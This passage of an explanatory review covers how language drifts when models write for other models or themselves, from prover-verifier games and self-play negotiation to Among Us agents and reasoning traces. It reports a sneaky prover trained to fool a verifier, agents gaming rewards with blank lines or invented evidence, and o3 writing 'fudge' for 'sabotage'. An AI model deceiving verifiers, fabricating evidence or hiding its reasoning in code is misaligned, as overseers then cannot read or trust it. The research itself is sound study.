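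This improvement depended on the reward. When the researchers gave more priority to correctness for the helpful prover and to errors for the sneaky prover, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart. The sneaky prover also did not consistently need more training to fool the verifier in later rounds. Rewarding the sneaky prover for a high score encourages it to copy the helpful style, after which the verifier can no longer use style to distinguish them.

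#### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its reasoning into a readable proof. They also worried that pressure on the reasoning itself might encourage a model to hide its intentions. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system from smaller models. They trained a solver for correctness and froze it, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier without changing the answers.

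The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%. The translator therefore avoided the tax almost completely. But Kim and Lee point out that the ordinary prover may have done so badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

The translations became shorter and more structured, but the researchers did not test them on people. A translation also doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer. Since the translator keeps the solver's answers, about 43% of its proofs argue for a wrong answer, and a person would still have to notice the error.

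### When writing for the listener also helped people

How much a speaker has to explain depends partly on what information the listener already has. CLIP could not identify the target image without the caption, and the small verifier could not reliably solve the problems alone. Both needed information that a person would also need. RoBERTa already had the review as input, so the prompt only had to elicit the right response. The prompt experiment also used correct labels, so tying the reward to the truth is not enough to make a message readable.

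The size of the verifier mattered for a similar reason. Training went much the same way when the verifier's pretraining had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, the solutions degenerated. One filled its opening with "useful notations" and gave a man's age as 385 when the correct answer was 45. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't follow even a good argument, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They caution that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

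Repeatedly retraining the verifier was not enough either. In another version, the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly over the rounds. However, this result also comes from the flawed pilot.

A harder game can also make the listener's quirks matter more. When Dessì and colleagues replaced 10 of the 99 random distractors with images similar to the target, retrieval on MS COCO rose only from 84.8% to 85.2%, while BLEU fell from 32.3 to 29.2. Retrieval on web images fell slightly. Dessì and colleagues suspect that the captioner had begun to fit the quirks of its one frozen listener, and suggest switching between several listeners during training.

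## Language models writing for copies of themselves, 2024–2026

Unlike a frozen listener, a copy of the speaker can adopt the speaker's private conventions, because each update that changes how the model writes also changes how it reads. Developers now train language models with this kind of listener in two ways. They have copies of one model talk to each other and train on the results, or they reward a single model for correct answers given after long written reasoning, which the model reads as it writes.

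### The negotiation game with a larger model

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the game of books, hats and balls with GPT-3.5. The negotiation agents of 2017 had needed human dialogues to keep their English during training. Liao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the rules, and their main method uses neither human dialogues nor a KL penalty:

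1. Two copies of the model, with different private values for the items, play 500 games.
2. The researchers score each dialogue from each player's side and keep those with above-average scores.
3. They fine-tune the model to imitate the dialogues they kept.
4. The new model plays the next 500 games, for up to ten rounds.

They also varied how much the players' interests overlapped. A player who gets *X* points while the partner gets *Y* receives the reward *X* + λ*Y*. The game is the original when λ is 0, fully cooperative when λ is 1, and zero-sum when λ is −1. The table shows average scores before training and at their best afterward. The scores with people come from 1,175 dialogues with a pool of 60 paid workers.

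| Game | Copies, before | Copies, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (λ = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The gains carried over to people, unlike in 2017, when reinforcement learning slightly lowered the agents' scores with people. But GPT-3.5 was very bad at this game before training. Two untrained copies reached a valid deal only 6.8% of the time, and they often failed because they invented items or contradicted what they had just agreed. After ten rounds of training on the original game, copies reached a deal 96.4% of the time, and the model's rate with people rose from 13.3% to 76.5%.

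This accounts for almost all of the improvement with people. In the original version, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29 across all games with people, but −0.04 among those that ended in a deal. In games between copies, the same restriction lowered the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.34. The copies therefore also got somewhat better at dividing the items with each other, but that skill did not transfer to games with people. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned to follow the rules and stop making things up.

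A model with this much to learn can become far more useful to people before it develops a private convention. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, and that a model pretrained on text from many people may act like a population of partners.

In the cooperative game, the average score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. After ten rounds, people and the model reached a deal in 64.0% of games, compared with 91.0% for two copies of the model. A perfect division is worth 15 points on average, so a 64.0% rate of agreement limits the average score to about 9.6, two points below the peak. Dialogues had grown much longer, and people sometimes didn't finish reading a long message and then entered a deal that didn't match. A copy of the model processes every word of a long message, so self-play put little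 pressure on the model to keep messages short.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on dialogues GPT-4 produced for the original game. Two rounds of self-play then raised the model's score with people from 4.2 to 5.8, but a third lowered it to 3.6. In that third round, the score between copies fell only from 5.8 to 5.6. The single drop with people could be noise, but anyone tracking only the score between copies would have missed it.

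### Rewarding speech by what listeners believe

In a negotiation, the score depends fairly directly on what the players said, but in other games many events come between a sentence and the result. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) trained models to play a text version of Among Us, in which four crewmates do chores in a grid of rooms while a disguised fifth player, the imposter, tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, each player speaks twice, and then everyone votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their chores.

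Winning or losing says little about which sentence helped. The researchers therefore asked every living crewmate before and after each message whom it would vote for, and rewarded the speaker for the change in

*B* = Σ *pₖ*(imposter),

where *pₖ*(imposter) is the probability that crewmate *k* gives to the true imposter. If three crewmates move from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the speaker earns 0.6. The visual dialogue agents of 2017 earned a similar reward after each exchange.

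The speaker can only learn from this reward if the listeners draw sensible conclusions. Each crewmate is therefore also trained to lower −log *p*(imposter) whenever it has to vote. This trains listeners to form accurate beliefs about the game, but it doesn't require the crewmates to communicate in English. If they all came to use "Blue" for the green player, their predictions could be just as accurate. After several failed attempts, Sarkar and colleagues found other ways to keep the discussions in English.

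One was a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, RWKV, which has 1.5 billion weights. When the penalty was too low, every model trained with reinforcement learning began to output random tokens within a few iterations. Performance also stopped improving, so the drift didn't help the agents win.

Another failure produced no strange text. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to send a blank line instead of speaking. Only the imposter then spoke, so the crewmates voted out whoever had spoken, and they won almost every game against an imposter that had not yet adapted. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because a blank line can be a single token. If the pretrained model gave that token a probability of 1%, the KL divergence from always choosing it would be 4.6 nats. For a 20-token sentence, the KL divergence would be 13.9 nats if training had doubled the probability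 of each token.

Freezing one crewmate prevents the others from identifying the imposter by who speaks, because the frozen crewmate keeps talking. The frozen crewmate has learned to interpret discussions among untrained models, which also gives the speakers an incentive to stay understandable to a partner who doesn't share their convention.

The models also began to put game commands into their discussions, because training had made those tokens more likely everywhere. To counter this, Sarkar and colleagues also trained the models to predict the next description of the room, which kept them training on ordinary text.

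The full method won twice as many games as reinforcement learning that rewarded only wins and chores. Most of that gain came from training the listeners, and the speaking reward added relatively little. The trained crewmates named suspects and offered evidence, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" when the body was in that room, but they sometimes made the evidence up. The speaking reward depends on whether a sentence moves votes toward the real imposter, whether or not the sentence is true. If crewmates learn to treat such a sentence as an accusation rather than a report of something seen, the drift is pragmatic. The reported win rates come from games among models, so they can't show what a human crewmate would have concluded.

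### Shorthand that people can learn

Some changes in language help human listeners who are present when the changes happen. In a repeated reference game, people who first describe a picture in a full sentence soon use only two or three words. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that language models don't reliably do this when prompted, even with an explanation and examples.

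Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model that accepts images, to describe pictures in as few words as a listener needs. The speaker and a model listener played 20 turns with the same four pictures, so each picture was the target five times. On every turn the speaker produced four descriptions, and the listener guessed the target from each. The researchers trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked over every description that was longer or failed. For example, if "red kite" and "a red kite flying over the beach" both succeed and "kite" fails, the speaker is trained to prefer "red kite" over the other two.

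The speaker has a reason to use words consistently, even though this rule doesn't require it. Both players can see the earlier turns, so a description that reuses words from one that worked can be even shorter and still succeed. The listener was trained on ordinary captions and then kept fixed.

With human listeners, the model's messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, abstract shapes with no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained only for success. The speaker trained only for success was more accurate overall, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during a game. When a speaker was trained only to be brief, a model listener's accuracy was close to chance.

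The efficient speaker dropped function words such as "the" first, much as people do in the same game. This would register as structural drift on a fluency score. Human listeners could follow the shortened descriptions because they had seen the longer ones and learned the right answer after every guess. The test did not show whether a newcomer could follow the last turn, since every listener had played from the start.

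Models that write only to each other can shorten their messages in ways that people find harder to read. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) prompted agents to compress the messages they sent each other, with no extra training. Two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro used 39% fewer tokens and kept 96.6% of their uncompressed score. Gemini paired with GPT-5.4 used 44% fewer and kept 99.7%. A reward for short messages between agents could therefore build on a hard-to-read style that the models can already write and understand.

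### Certifying the terms that agents share

Developers who can't keep two agents' language from changing can still test whether the agents mean the same thing by it. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing one word at a time. Both agents judge whether a term like "spam" applies to each of a series of cases, such as posts on a website, and can say yes, say no or stay neutral. A case counts as a contradiction if one agent says yes and the other says no.

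The method uses an upper confidence bound on the true rate of contradiction, because a low rate in a small sample may be luck. With a limit of 6% and 95% confidence, a term with 2 contradictions in 100 comparisons passes, with a bound of 5.9%, while a term with 3 fails, with a bound of 7.3%. Both agents must also give a clear yes or no for the term often enough. The agents then use only certified terms for decisions they need to agree on.

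To test this on language models, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small Qwen model on differently labeled moderation examples. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Restricting the copies to those two reduced their disagreement on new cases by 51%, from 5.3% to 2.6%. With 50 test cases and two terms, there were at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% corresponds to only one or two contradictions. The restriction would also seriously limit a moderator, who would lose "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate".

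Meanings can change after certification, so Schoenegger and colleagues repeat the tests periodically. In a simulation with artificial agents, they changed what one agent meant by a term, and disagreement on the certified vocabulary rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting removed the term and brought disagreement back to about 2%.

The certificate covers agreement between the two agents, not between the agents and people. The translation agents that both used "punk" for a child could have passed a test on that word, since they would often have agreed on which pictures it fitted. The test would expose the change only if a person took the place of one agent. The certificate also covers only single words, and two agents can agree on "high" and on "risk" but still disagree about "high-risk".

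### Reasoning as a message to oneself

A language model's language can drift without a second agent. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers a hard question. Each new word depends on the words already there, so the model acts as both speaker and listener. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks only the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so the trace affects the reward only through what the same model does next.

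The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well but produced traces that were hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For the next version, R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then used reinforcement learning that also encouraged the model to keep to one language. According to Sullivan and Koller, penalising the model for mixing languages made the traces more readable but lowered performance.

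Other experiments also link language mixing to performance. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more of it on harder tasks. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traced it to RLVR by comparing models from different stages of training, then prevented a trained model from switching between English and Chinese. The model solved significantly fewer problems on MATH500, a standard mathematics test. This model had already learned to mix languages, and one that had practised in a single language throughout might lose less accuracy.

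Mixing languages is also drift in a somewhat different sense from "table table table". Bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence too, as Sullivan and Koller point out, and a reader who knows both languages can follow them.

Other traces are harder to defend. Sullivan and Koller reproduce lines from GPT-5's internal reasoning, including "Ear illusions." and "But forging above", followed by stray quotation marks. Words can also change meaning in a sentence that stays fluent. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 consistently used words like "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its traces.

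Text that people can't read may still help the model that writes it. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, which found unreadable stretches in otherwise sensible reasoning traces from leading models. Removing those stretches considerably lowered performance, and Sullivan and Koller infer that the model can read them. The extra words could also help by giving the model more steps of computation before it answers, whatever the words are. In that case the stretches would not be a private language, because they would have no meaning.

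### What the reward permits

Sullivan and Koller try to work out when reinforcement learning makes traces drift. For a problem *x*, a trace *z* and an answer *y*, they define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E*ₓ* [ KL( *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ‖ π(*z*, *y* | *x*) ) ],

where *P* is the probability that people would write that trace and answer. Nobody can calculate *P*, so the definition is useful only for proofs. Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about it:

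- **Theorem 1:** Training that never lowers the reward for right answers can lead to unlimited drift.
- **Theorem 2:** Supervised training that never fits its examples worse than at the start keeps drift below some finite limit.
- **Theorem 3:** For any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward.

Suppose that people explain a problem plainly 99% of the time and oddly 1% of the time, and get the right answer 90% of the time either way. The table gives the drift of several models in nats.

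| Explanations | Right answers | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people's | 90% | 0 |
| Same as people's | 99% | 0.14 |
| Same as people's | 99.99% | 0.60 |
| Odd 99.99% of the time | 90% | 9.06 |
| Odd 99.99% of the time | 99.99% | 9.66 |

In the fourth row, almost every explanation is odd, but the reward is the same as in the first. Making odd explanations even more frequent increases the drift without limit (Theorem 1). The proof similarly combines the starting model with one that always writes the trace people are least likely to write and then gives the best answer, and gradually increases the second model's share.

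The theorem shows that such a path exists, but not that training follows it. A pretrained model rarely samples the traces that people are least likely to write, so reinforcement learning has little chance to strengthen them. Sullivan and Koller accept this, writing that RLVR allows drift but does not cause it by itself, and that a given supervised run may drift further than a given reinforcement run. They also cite "RL's Razor" as a reason drift may stay small.

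The limit in Theorem 2 is finite but may be very large. It grows with the largest ratio of the probability that people would write some text to the probability of that text in the training data. The theorem also doesn't require readable examples, so a model that learns to imitate another model's garbled traces satisfies the theorem and still writes garbled traces.

The second and third rows of the table show why Theorem 3 doesn't imply that keeping traces readable requires giving up some reward, as Sullivan and Koller interpret it. The models in those rows explain things exactly as people do, and their drift comes entirely from giving more right answers. A drift limit of 1 nat would rule out the odd explanations while still allowing plain ones with 99.9998% right answers. The theorem holds because a limit of 2 nats would allow slightly more, but the difference is negligible.

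Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift can come from the answers alone, but they still count it, because a right answer after people's usual faulty reasoning gives that reasoning a new meaning. But the model could instead write the correct argument that a few people would write. Suppose that 1% of people solve the problem with a clear argument and the other 99% make the same mistake. A model that gives the clear argument 99.99% of the time has a drift of 9.06 nats, as much as the model with odd explanations in the fourth row, even though all its traces are readable and an expert would recognise the reasoning. The definition compares the model with what people typically write, so it can't distinguish writing that is better than usual from writing that is worse.

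The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that requiring readable reasoning reduces performance, as DeepSeek's language penalty apparently did, but it doesn't prove that this must happen. The loss can also depend on where developers ask for readability, since using a separate translator in prover-verifier training avoided nearly all of it.

### Thirty runs on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller's experiment with Llama, Gemma and Qwen used GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times on the dataset's worked solutions, for 30 runs in total.

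To measure readability, the researchers cut each trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had three other models read each fragment and guess the answer. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The researchers plotted these scores for both kinds of training and calculated the area between the curves. A negative value means that the readers did worse with traces from reinforcement learning. Because the values are areas, not percentages, they mainly show the direction of the difference and how the models compare.

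| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| After reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Readability difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Readability difference, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

The last row compares versions from the two methods that solved about the same share of problems. The gap remains for Llama and Gemma, so the higher accuracy of supervised training doesn't explain it.

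Qwen differs because it had much less to learn. After answering, all the untrained models went on to invent and solve new problems until they ran out of space, and the grader counted only the last answer. Qwen had often given the right answer earlier, so just learning to stop would have raised its score from 20% to about 61%, roughly two-thirds of its total gain. Training could therefore reward correct solutions that Qwen already wrote, whereas Llama and Gemma wrote few.

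Gemma had even fewer than Llama, yet its gap was smaller. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to the training algorithm, which learns by comparing many attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, there is none to reinforce, so training hardly changes a model that almost never succeeds, or its language.

The comparison is limited by its use of supervised models as the baseline. Supervised training teaches a model to copy the dataset's solutions, which may make its traces clearer than before. A negative value could therefore mean that reinforcement learning made the traces harder to follow, that supervised training made them easier to follow, or both. Measuring the untrained models the same way would help separate these explanations.

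The reader models have only half a billion to about one billion weights, so they may miss an answer that a person would get because they can't do the arithmetic. They may also get an answer from text that a person couldn't read, since the unreadable prompts of 2022 often worked on several models. Sullivan and Koller argue that three different reader models are unlikely to have drifted in the same direction, but that doesn't make them equivalent to people.

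Sullivan and Koller's printed examples suggest that a person could follow most of the traces. One problem asks what a dog's grooming costs after a 30% discount on $100. The trace from the reinforcement-trained Llama begins "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracts $30 and ends with the right price. Writing "the dog" for the dog's grooming is a small semantic drift. Another trace calculates two fewer than 25 as "2 - 25 = 23". The traces restate each quantity in a stiff formula, but they are much easier to understand than the lines from GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this difference and attribute it to the size of their models and the easy problems that such models can learn.

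#### Whether each run drifts its own way

The researchers then replaced the outside readers with sibling runs, models of the same type trained by the same method from a different random start. Reinforcement-trained siblings understood one another less well than supervised siblings did for Llama (a difference of −0.17) and Gemma (−0.09), but better for Qwen (+0.56).

Sibling models trained by supervised learning all imitate the same solutions, so their language becomes more similar. In reinforcement learning, each run reinforces whichever of its own random attempts succeeded. Two runs can settle on different wordings that earn the same reward, just as two pairs of agents can choose different codes for the same three animals. Qwen's runs started with a method that already solved the problems, so they were less likely to diverge.

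Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction and that even a model trained on the same data may not be able to follow another's reasoning. But the siblings also differed in mathematical skill. Supervised Llama and Gemma were better at mathematics than their reinforcement-trained counterparts, and supervised Qwen was worse, so in all three pairs the model that was better at mathematics was also better at reading the reasoning. When the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, the differences in reading were −0.15, −0.14 and +0.39, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

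Siblings may still share part of the drift. In every comparison, reinforcement-trained traces from Llama and Gemma had a smaller disadvantage with siblings than with outside readers. For Llama's best versions, the difference was −0.17 with siblings and −0.24 with outsiders. It is unclear how much of this comes from a common dialect, because the two groups of readers differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would give the same traces to a sibling and to an equally skilled model that had learned mathematics from a different source.
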